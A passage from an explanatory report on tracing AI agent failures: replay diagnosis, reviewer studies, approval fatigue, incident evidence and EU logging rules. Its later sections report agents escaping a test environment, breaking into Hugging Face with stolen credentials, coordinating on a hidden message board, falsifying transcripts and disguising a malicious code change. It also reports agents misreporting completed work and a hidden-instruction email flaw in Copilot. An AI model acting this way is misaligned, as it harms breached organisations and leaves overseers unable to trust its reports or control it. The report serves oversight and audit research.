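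The five remaining mistakes suggest a second cause, perhaps the customer's question about the invoice. The engineer could remove that question in another 20 runs, and make both changes in 20 more. If two causes interact, testing them one at a time can overstate or understate the effect of each. Shah addresses this with the Shapley value, which averages a step's effect over different combinations of the other steps. In a synthetic test where two steps caused failure only together, those steps scored 0.44 and 0.45, and a third, irrelevant step scored about zero.

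This experiment worked because the engineer suspected the record. When no cause is suspected, Shah's method has the agent decide again at each step in turn, with nothing corrected, and measures how often the outcome changes. Deciding again at an early step also changes everything after it, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. The method therefore picks the last step where a new decision still makes a measurable difference.

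### A repair is not always the cause

Some researchers now use replay to score diagnoses. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, collected 62 failures from a simulated online shop, where agents had to pay compensation for late deliveries or handle product recalls. A diagnosing model read each failed run and proposed one replacement action $a'$ at one step $t$. The original agent then continued from there five times, and five more times after its own original action $a_t$. The score is the difference in success rates:

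$$\hat{\rho}(t,a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a_t)$$

Here $Y_j$ is 1 if continuation $j$ succeeded and 0 if it failed. Subtracting the second term matters because agents often recover by themselves. When Canale and Soulis restarted the runs at random steps without correcting anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but none of the differences between the models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model fixed, possibly because a single action couldn't undo several independent mistakes. When one model diagnosed all the failures a second time, it chose the same step as before in only 74% of them.

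In one late-delivery case, nine models replaced the email to the customer at step 43. After each replacement, the agent succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five with the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead gave a diagnosis that sounded sensible and changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. All five continuations then failed, although three of five had succeeded with the original refund.

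A repair can work without correcting the original cause. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that doesn't read the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy or correcting the amount could fix the outcome. An operator can use either repair to get the customer the right refund, but an engineer who wants to prevent the next wrong refund needs to know that the agent skipped the policy at step 5.

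### Input attribution and model internals

Input scores from SHAP or LIME can help explain a single decision. At step 4 of the ticket run, an engineer could hide different combinations of the customer record, the question about the invoice and the empty outage page, and see how the probability of choosing billing changes. This is close to a small replay, and it requires the exact input and many calls to the same model. Chaduvula and colleagues add that such scores help only if the record also includes the agent's state and the tools it could have chosen, and if someone can connect the scores for single steps into an account of the whole run.

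Researchers can also look at activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Naagarajan and Streif recorded them at each turn of an agent's run and measured how far they departed from those in successful runs. Given one failed and one successful run, this measure correctly identified the failed one 79% of the time, compared with 64% for picking the longer transcript. But if 5% of runs fail and an alarm based on this measure goes off for 10% of successful runs, only a quarter of the alarms are real failures. On the three test sets where always naming the last step works best, the activation method was worse than that rule at finding the decisive step.

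Zheng and colleagues looked inside a different model, the one reading the transcript afterwards. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of Qwen 7B, a small open model, using runs with labelled mistakes. The classifier found the mistaken step in 47.6% of the generated runs, while Qwen's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. So Qwen's activations contained information that its answers didn't reflect. GPT-5.6 Terra did slightly better than the classifier when asked directly, so a company that can use a large model gains little from this method so far.

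Methods for finding the cause require very different levels of access. To study the agent's own activations, a company needs the model's weights, the numbers that define it, and must either record the activations during the run or save the exact inputs and recompute the activations later. Customers of hosted models usually can't do either. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues point out that a separate open model can read a proprietary agent's log instead. This requires only the text, but it provides evidence about the text, not about the computation that sent the ticket to billing.

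### Testing diagnosis on real failures

All the results above come from benchmarks, simulations or synthetic models, not from companies tracing real failures such as a customer's misrouted ticket or a payment that went wrong. There is some evidence that automatic diagnoses are useful. When Deng and colleagues fed theirs into a system that writes guidance for agents, accuracy on later tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points. But *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) still lists finding root causes in long runs as an open problem.

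In a convincing test, companies would save restorable copies of their systems for a random sample of runs, before anyone knew which would fail. For each failure, a model would produce a diagnosis with a confidence level. The diagnosis could be a cause and a correction, or a finding that there was no single cause. Researchers would replay the run only after they had this diagnosis and had checked that unedited replays behaved like the original system. They would replay it perhaps 20 times with the correction and 20 times without it.

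If a model's corrections worked about 90% of the time when it gave them a 90% chance of working, a support manager could act on them without repeating the experiment. The manager would also need to know how often the model picked a harmless detail as the cause. To measure that, researchers could test the model on failures whose cause they already knew from a replay, leaving other suspicious details in the record, such as a customer's question about an invoice.

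## Whether people find errors by reading the record

Few companies will replay every doubtful run. More often, someone will read part of the record and decide whether the agent did its job. All three views of a good explanation rely on this reader to notice mistakes, because even a complete log doesn't help someone who sees a mistake and doesn't recognize it. Researchers have started to test readers by showing them finished runs, some with wrong results, and counting how many errors they catch.

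### Three studies of one web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a system whose agent works in a web browser. The system shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Of the 31 attempts that finished, 16 ended with a wrong result. The hardest task, working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, went wrong in ten of 12 attempts. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got to the right answer. In a simpler task, the agent wrote that it had put three items in a shopping cart.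 The participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order, a "citation" version explained the answer in prose with links to screenshots, and a "specification" listed what a correct answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly in 9 of 23 cases with the flowchart, 12 with the citations and 15 with the specification. Each type of summary had its own tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

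Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process looked reasonable, or that they would have done much the same. The flowchart makes this mistake more likely. To work out the price of the aquarium passes, a careful person would open the aquarium's website, look up the ticket prices and multiply by four visits. The flowchart shows the same steps when the agent has guessed one of the prices. Readers who compare the agent's steps with their own learn whether it approached the task properly, but not whether it read each page correctly.

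Readers also needed to see the agent's process. With the specification, which gives the least detail about the agent's steps, they went back to the original record eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. They also took longest with the specification, at nearly nine minutes per answer.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display that linked a checklist of requirements and assumptions to the matching text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the original display for four and the new one for four. The published averages imply these counts:

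| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing an error (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the individual results. Participants who caught an error did so 41 seconds sooner with the new display. Their times typically varied by about 62 seconds, so the effect is −0.65, where the minus sign means less time. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The effect on accuracy was only 0.18, and all of it came from two right answers that participants wrongly rejected with the original display. Among people who missed an error, the effect on confidence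 was 0.85.

The time saving is uncertain because its 95% interval, −1.54 to 0.12, includes zero. The estimate also covers only the errors that participants caught. Over all answers, they were only 12 seconds faster. The interval for the effect on confidence barely excludes zero.

The checklist may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent falsely claimed to have met a requirement, the reader saw a green tick next to that requirement. Presenting an agent's account more clearly can also make its false claims more convincing.

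### Showing the pages behind an answer

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) takes readers back to the web pages the agent used. Two researchers first labelled every step of 96 web-agent runs by whether a reader would need it to trace or check the answer. On average, only 3.1 of 12.3 steps (25%) and 2.2 of 5.2 pages were needed. In the other steps, the agent loaded home pages, scrolled, repeated failed actions or followed searches it later abandoned.

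That quarter may be enough to check an answer, but not to check whether the agent followed the rules. The labelling excluded failed attempts and blocked pages because they contributed nothing to the result. In the case of the split £14,000 payment, a filter using the same criterion would hide the blocked request from the auditor.

HANSEL gives a language model the question, the agent's answer and the log, and the model picks out the pages that support the answer. HANSEL then opens those pages live, repeats the agent's searches, filters and scrolling, and highlights the relevant parts in red. In one example, a user asked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. The reopened page shows the right filter and sort order, but the location is set to Highland Park instead of Detroit. The reader can change the location on the page and get the right listing without starting again. The model found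 86% of the pages that the researchers labelled as evidence, so a reader who looks only at its selection will sometimes miss one that matters.

In a test of HANSEL, 14 people from a university each checked eight answers, four with HANSEL and four with a display of the agent's answer and source links. Both displays included the full list of steps. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had to submit the correct answer, which is harder than saying that an answer is wrong.

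| Outcome | Answer and links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a correct answer | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Typical effort rating (scale of 1 to 7) | 4.39 | 2.89 |
| Correct when the agent was right | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Average confidence (scale of 1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

HANSEL significantly reduced time and effort and raised confidence, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Participants never left HANSEL's window in half of the correct trials, whereas with the ordinary display they nearly always opened a browser, often to repeat the agent's steps. Some HANSEL users also had the habit that misled readers of the flowchart. Zhang, Hwang and Nam saw them check that the agent had taken the expected actions and accept the answer without examining whether those actions were correct.

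### Looking up a fact and noticing a mistake

People do better when they know what they are looking for. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) quizzed eight people on two long records, with questions such as how the agent had divided its time and which files it had produced. Participants were told in the quiz where to find the relevant information. With a new viewer, they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and answered 93% correctly instead of 80%. One person's score of 50% with the older viewer accounts for part of the difference in accuracy.

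A good viewer will probably help an auditor check whether an approval came before a payment, because the auditor knows which entries to look for. A code reviewer who wants to know whether anything is wrong doesn't know where to look.

Finding errors takes longer when the run is longer. In *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 12 researchers described how they review agents' research runs, some of which last more than 19 hours. At least nine said they needed an hour or more to make sense of the results. One spent 30 minutes to an hour reviewing runs that had taken the agent half an hour at most. Asking the agent for a summary helps only partly, because the reader may not know to ask about a particular decision, such as the use of a scoring rule that discarded partly correct answers.

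Atlas draws the run as a tree of the directions the agent followed, postponed or ruled out. In a study with 14 people, participants said Atlas made the agent's decisions clearer and the work easier. The two web-agent studies are a reason not to treat these opinions as evidence that people would find more errors, because in both, readers' confidence rose much more than their accuracy.

### When people approve many actions

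An approver has to notice an error before the agent acts, usually within seconds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the permission requests they see. This rate alone is weak evidence that they miss errors, because most of the commands are probably safe.

A test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to the blog Hyrax, Anthropic's testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it used the comparison to justify switching most of its subscription plans to automatic checking. But manual approval would look like a good safeguard only if the testers' figure were far too low.

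At that rate, an approval is almost no evidence that a command is safe. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous, and a developer approves 97% of the safe ones and 86.4% of the dangerous ones. About 0.9 in 100 approved commands would be dangerous, barely fewer than the 1 in 100 before review.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and infers that users read plans carefully but click through individual commands. That inference is plausible, but people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean they caught an error.

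Part of the problem is how little approval requests show. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in working products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 reports about agents working with files, lists user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request gave users too little information. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

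People were more selective in an experiment where each request described the action in everyday language, including the data, recipient or amount. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions.

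| How the system decided | People | Requests per person | Out-of-task actions approved when asked | Out-of-task actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 34 | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40%) | 60% |
| A model let some actions through and asked about the rest | 44 | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46%) | 54% |
| The person set rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 35 | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (67%) | 40% |

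In the first group, people approved 94% of the actions that the tasks required and 40% of those that they didn't. Out-of-task actions made up 39% of the requests but about 21% of the approvals, so approval was some evidence that a task required the action. People still approved many out-of-task actions, but they spent only about eight seconds on each request and had no real money at stake.

People who received fewer requests were not more careful. The groups with 10 or 11 requests approved a larger share of the out-of-task actions they saw than the group with 18. In the third group, people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and they then approved two-thirds of the time. They felt as much in control as the other groups did. Comparisons with this group are less reliable because some members joined after random assignment had ended, and because members'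 own rules determined which requests they saw.

An out-of-task action isn't always an error. In the first group, 88% of people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which seems harmless, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may want it. Excluding the airport call, the group's approval rate for out-of-task actions falls from 40% to 32%.

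Even an attentive reviewer can't see what an approval request leaves out. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in that action. Someone asked to approve the second half of the split payment, for example, would also need to see the first half and the blocked request.

Companies should also be careful about treating a long history of approvals as evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. A system that learns from such a history to stop asking could treat approvals that someone gave because they were tired as standing permission.

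### Who took part and what they checked

The studies of web agents are too small to show whether better displays improve accuracy. HANSEL's users corrected 68% of the agent's wrong answers, and users of the ordinary display corrected 61%. To detect a difference of that size reliably, a study would need roughly 700 judgements of wrong answers for each display, assuming independent judgements. Zhang, Hwang and Nam had 28, so a real improvement could easily have gone unnoticed. The rise in confidence is better supported because two separate teams found it with different displays.

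Some features of the studies probably made errors easier to catch. Participants knew their job was to check the answers, half of which were wrong, and they could redo the task in a browser. By contrast, a support manager expects most tickets to be fine, and an auditor can't repeat a nine-month-old payment to see what happens. The runs also came from older models, and newer agents may make fewer mistakes that a quick look would reveal.

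Other differences favour professionals. Auditors are trained, know which controls they are testing and can ask for more evidence. A support manager can compare 50 similar tickets, whereas these participants judged one run at a time. None of the studies specifically recruited auditors or support managers, and none used a company's own payments or tickets, so nobody knows how much expertise would help.

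### Four kinds of record for a code reviewer

Better evidence may come first from code review. Treude and Baltes plan an experiment comparing reviews based only on the diff (the lines that changed) with reviews in which people also have the prompt, a short rationale or the full session record. Developers disagree about whether the extra material would help. In interviews for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026), one said that if code works and looks good, it doesn't matter how the author prompted the AI. Another thought the history would show which parts needed a closer look.

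Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with AI reviewers in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*. They collected 339 code changes by agents and generated 882 review comments by comparing each change with a known solution. They then counted how many of the problems in those comments the AI reviewers also found. The reviewers found 23.0% when given the diff and the surrounding code. The full transcript raised this to 25.9%, but it helped in only four of six combinations of coding agent and review tool. Four other ways of presenting or using the transcript did better, and the best, a map linked to the evidence, reached 30.4%.

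In one case, an agent's mistaken claim in the transcript helped a reviewer find an error. The agent was adding a feature to a data-conversion library and wrote that developers' custom conversion rules would still work. The reviewer tested this with a small example and found that the new code ignored the rules. The diff didn't contain that assumption, so a reviewer who had only the diff might not have thought to test it. Human readers in the web-agent studies more often took the agent's account as reassurance.

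These results don't predict how well people will do. A language model can read a long transcript without getting bored. GPT-5.6 Sol also both wrote the reference comments and reviewed the code, which may have made it better at finding the problems on the list.

The planned experiment could narrow the disagreement about what to keep. If reviewers with a short rationale catch as many defects as reviewers with the full session, Barba's advice not to keep the transcript looks sound for this purpose. If reviewers with the full session catch more in a reasonable time, companies that sell session storage will have evidence they now lack. If neither record helps reviewers catch more defects than the diff alone, a project would need another reason to save sessions, such as investigating faults later.

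The experiment would be most useful if some of the rationales were wrong, since agents often misreport their work. An inaccurate rationale may cause reviewers to miss a defect, even if accurate ones help them. The researchers would also need to record false alarms, time and confidence, because reviewers might become more confident in work whose defects they missed, and a count of defects found wouldn't show this.

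## Whether the record survives and reaches those who need it

Every reader in these studies had the record on a screen. After a real incident, the people with the most urgent questions may work outside the organisation that ran the agent. They may have only the evidence their own organisation holds, or may not know that anything happened.

### Two halves of one attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, was the first public account and described the intruder as an autonomous system of AI agents. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know which model had caused them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

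The agents used login credentials they had found on the internet, which belonged to real Hugging Face users. The account names in Hugging Face's own logs would therefore have pointed to people who had nothing to do with the attack.

OpenAI had transcripts that identified the models, but at first it didn't know that the transcripts described the attack on Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the main break-in to 11–13 July. It noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the company. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July.

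Some of the evidence had reached OpenAI's staff earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to a test in which agents were exchanging messages through an internal service, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found signs that someone had gained administrator-level control of that service. A better log would not have fixed the problem OpenAI describes, which was that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages.

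### Six days inside OpenAI

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days over three visits at OpenAI's premises investigating how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had used an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

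OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of the company's internal investigation. The outsiders also had no mandate to find out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

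The investigators worked from over 70,000 messages and files the agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' full reasoning. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the model that had driven most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

The choice of transcripts affected what the investigators understood. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. From these, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage of a project. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, and learned that PHASEONE was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the others' work.

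To check how much was still missing, Wijk and colleagues looked for the action that wrote each of 100 randomly chosen messages. They estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board. The transcripts contained only a little over 90% of that activity, because many of them had gaps. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the team estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, and the investigators could not rule out further tampering.

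Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, so the team had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts.

The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one run, an agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first had overstated the problem because the agent had approval. That approval had come from the other agents on the message board.

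The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. They also say people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version had over a hundred verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the published version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They state at the start that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report. The investigators accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future and that this influenced some drafting and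 redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The team's account of how many agents took part and how they communicated is fairly strong, because the team could check messages and transcripts against each other. Its explanations of why particular agents acted are weaker, because an unreliable model selected and summarised many of them. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI for answers to questions outside the team's scope.

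Nobody could have relied on the agents to report the attack. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* notes that only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and the investigators found none that went on to do so.

### Twelve weeks before the agency heard

In June 2026, another OpenAI agent, which had been researching medical spending, got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Unlike Hugging Face, which knew that someone had broken in, the agency did not notice.

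Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence of events, using emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The table below compares these events with the Hugging Face case.

| | Hugging Face | Services Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11–13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| The organisation noticed by itself | Within days | No |
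| OpenAI connected its agents to the breach | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the organisation | 20 July | 10 September |

The agent entered the portal between 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in UTC, the international reference time. OpenAI's notification email arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September Australian time, which was still 9 September in UTC. The delay was 83 days in either time zone, but TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counts 84 days from 18 June to the notification. The extra day doesn't matter here, but mixing time zones in the same way could make an approval appear to come after the payment it covered.

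OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. About four weeks later, it emailed a mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message about 36 hours after that, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The email described what the agent had done and included supporting evidence. So the record had survived, but people and procedures delayed it on its way to the agency.

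At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before informing people, but now thought it better to inform them even with partial information. Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It was searching about 50 petabytes of data for other forgotten incidents, at a cost of over $500,000 a day, which few companies could afford.

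Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct an agent's actions from a third party's records. In September 2026, researchers published a report on roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a little-used German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers used the wiki's edit history to rebuild pages that its moderators had deleted. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that the episode revived questions about how OpenAI had handled the Hugging Face breach.

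The researchers could do this because a wiki keeps every version of every page and lets anyone read them. Payment providers and hospitals don't keep a full public history of their records, and they shouldn't.

### What investigators need

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) start from the possible causes of an incident and work out what evidence would test each one. Some causes lie in the system itself, such as its training, its standing instructions or a fault in the harness. Others lie in its circumstances, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a misleading web page. The outdated customer record that sent the dental practice's ticket to billing would belong in this second group. The third group is what they call cognitive errors, where the agent overlooked something, misunderstood it, chose badly or carried out the choice badly. They use this term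 for visible flaws in behaviour, without assuming that the model thinks like a person.

They recommend putting some evidence into the incident report and keeping the more sensitive part for investigators who ask for it:

| Type of evidence | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Every input and output of the model and the harness's components, with times and identifiers |
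| System documentation and access | The exact version, public documentation, and settings such as temperature | Internal documentation, a history of changes, and secure access to the system for reconstruction |
| Tool information | Which tool and version, what it lets an agent do, and what access it requires | What the agent attempted, what came back, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

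Ezell and colleagues apply this to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers found that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public notices describe the flaw but don't establish whether the model mistook the hidden text for a request from its user, or recognised the text as malicious and complied anyway. Knowing which of these happened would help Microsoft choose a repair. To find out, an investigator would need the model's input and reasoning, though the reasoning might not reflect what produced the response.

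Tool information is easy to neglect because much of it never enters the agent's log. If an agent shops through a browser, its screenshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-sharing policy in an earlier session. What was in the basket before the run may also matter, and the shop may have the only record of it.

### Three organisations, one refund

Suppose the support agent that refunded £340 for a coffee machine runs on a hosted model and pays through an outside payment company. The evidence about that one refund is then in three places:

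| Organisation | What it may have | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The full reasoning, the exact model version and its settings | Whether the refund went through, and whether a supervisor approved it |
| Deployer (the shop that runs the agent) | The instructions, the action log and the approvals | The full reasoning, if the provider hides it |
| Tool owner (the payment company) | The refund and the account that requested it | The customer's message, the refund policy, and often the fact that an agent was involved |

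The shop and the payment company can answer most of an auditor's questions because together they have the records of the approval and the payment. A dispute about why the agent chose a refund over a replacement also involves the model provider.

Even inside one company, agents' output gets separated from the record of how it was produced. Nian and colleagues point out that people routinely copy the output into reports, emails and ticketing systems, which strip out the data about the run. A manager who finds a strange sentence in a ticket may be unable to tell which of several agents wrote it.

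How far a company can fix this depends on its relationship with the others. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: a single organisation governs every agent, several organisations share an environment and agree on rules for it, or agents meet in open environments, on public infrastructure with no common authority. A company can order its own departments to keep matching identifiers and require the same of a supplier by contract. Services Australia had no contract requiring OpenAI to record what its research agents did on the open internet or to hand over the record.

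An organisation that relies on another company's log can also lose evidence through that company's mistakes. According to OpenAI's status page, its engineers split a large service into smaller ones in November 2025 and failed to set one configuration value correctly. As a result, the audit logs for customers of its API, the interface through which software uses its models, stopped recording certain administrative changes, such as new users and new access keys. The missing entries did not concern agents' tool calls. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring, and no alarm existed for a fall in the number of entries, so OpenAI learned of the problem only when customers reported it in February 2026.

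Engineers fixed the fault within a few hours but could not fully restore the missing months. They rebuilt entries from other databases, which showed that someone had created a key but not who. The user, network address and session details existed nowhere else. If an agent had later misused one of those keys, its owner could not have learned from the restored log who created it, however many other entries the log held, as with the refund's missing approval field.

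OpenAI advised customers to consult their own identity and change records for that period. It also began recording in a second place the name of whoever made a change. It is probably worth keeping two copies, in different organisations, of the few facts that establish who was responsible.

### Identifying the author without a log

Nian and colleagues describe implicit execution tracing, a method for cases where the log is gone and an auditor has only the agents' text. It leaves a hidden statistical mark in the text as each agent writes, so it must be running before anything goes wrong.

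A language model chooses each token from several plausible candidates. A secret key for each agent makes certain choices slightly more likely, in a pattern that a reader wouldn't notice. An auditor with the keys can test each short stretch of text in turn to see which agent's pattern fits best. Where the best match changes, another agent probably took over.

The mark is much easier to detect in a longer text. In a simplified example with invented numbers, each key favours half of all tokens, and a marked agent picks favoured tokens 60% of the time. A passage of 200 tokens would then contain about 120 favoured ones, instead of the 100 expected by chance. Chance alone typically shifts that count by about seven, so an excess of 20 is fairly convincing. A passage of 20 tokens would contain about 12 favoured ones instead of ten, a difference that often occurs by chance.

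The researchers tested the method on text that four to six agents had written together:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Tokens matched to the right agent | 82% to 87% |
| Overlap between recovered passages and the true ones | 81% to 84% |
| Similarity between the recovered and true order of handovers (maximum 1) | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| Agents correctly identified after removal of all identifiers | 21.5% to 24.5% |
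| The same test with other methods | 0% to 4.2% |

The method's score drops sharply when identifiers are removed. It is then no better than the 17% to 25% expected from guessing among four to six equally likely agents, though the test probably required more than one guess per passage, since the other methods scored far below that range. Most attributions failed in this condition, which is the closest to a real missing log, so they are too unreliable to justify disciplining an employee or blaming a supplier.

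The method also recovers only authorship and the order of passages in the final text. It can't show which agents communicated during the work, whether someone approved it or which rule applied. It can't repair an altered record. An action such as a refund leaves no prose to examine, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack left mainly commands, which tend to be short and allow little choice of wording.

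Adding the marks also requires control over how the model picks its tokens, which customers of hosted models usually don't have, and somebody must keep the keys safe. So an auditor who has lost the log would still depend on a record that another organisation chose to create in advance.

### Duties to keep logs and report incidents

Under Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act, the company that provides a high-risk AI system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Because each must keep only the logs it controls, the record can stay split between them. A bank, for example, must keep the log from its own harness, but this duty does not give it a copy of the reasoning that its model provider holds.

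Six months would have been long enough for the Medicare case, but it is too short for an auditor who arrives after nine months, unless a financial rule requires the bank to keep the same records longer.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This rule is useful for agents because a hurried update to the harness can make a faithful replay impossible.

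These duties have had little practical effect so far because the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For systems that assess credit, the rules are postponed until December 2027.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty under Article 55 to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as death, serious damage to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. An agent reading internal files on a statistics portal doesn't clearly meet that definition.

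The Act also exempts research and testing on models before their release. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already available to the public, so the exemption might cover only some of the agents. Both reporting duties are owed to authorities, and neither article requires the company to tell the organisation whose systems its agent entered.

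Reports will also vary in quality until someone specifies how to investigate. Ezell and colleagues note that a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models called for the chain of events and a root cause analysis, but that the EU had not explained how to do that analysis or what information to use.

### The pressure to delete

However, privacy law limits how long records can be kept. Under the GDPR, an organisation may keep personal data only for as long as its stated purpose requires. A support transcript can contain a customer's address, bank details and health information, and the possibility of a future investigation is a weak reason to keep all of that for five years. The reason becomes much stronger once someone has complained, and the GDPR allows organisations to refuse a deletion request if they need the data for a legal claim.

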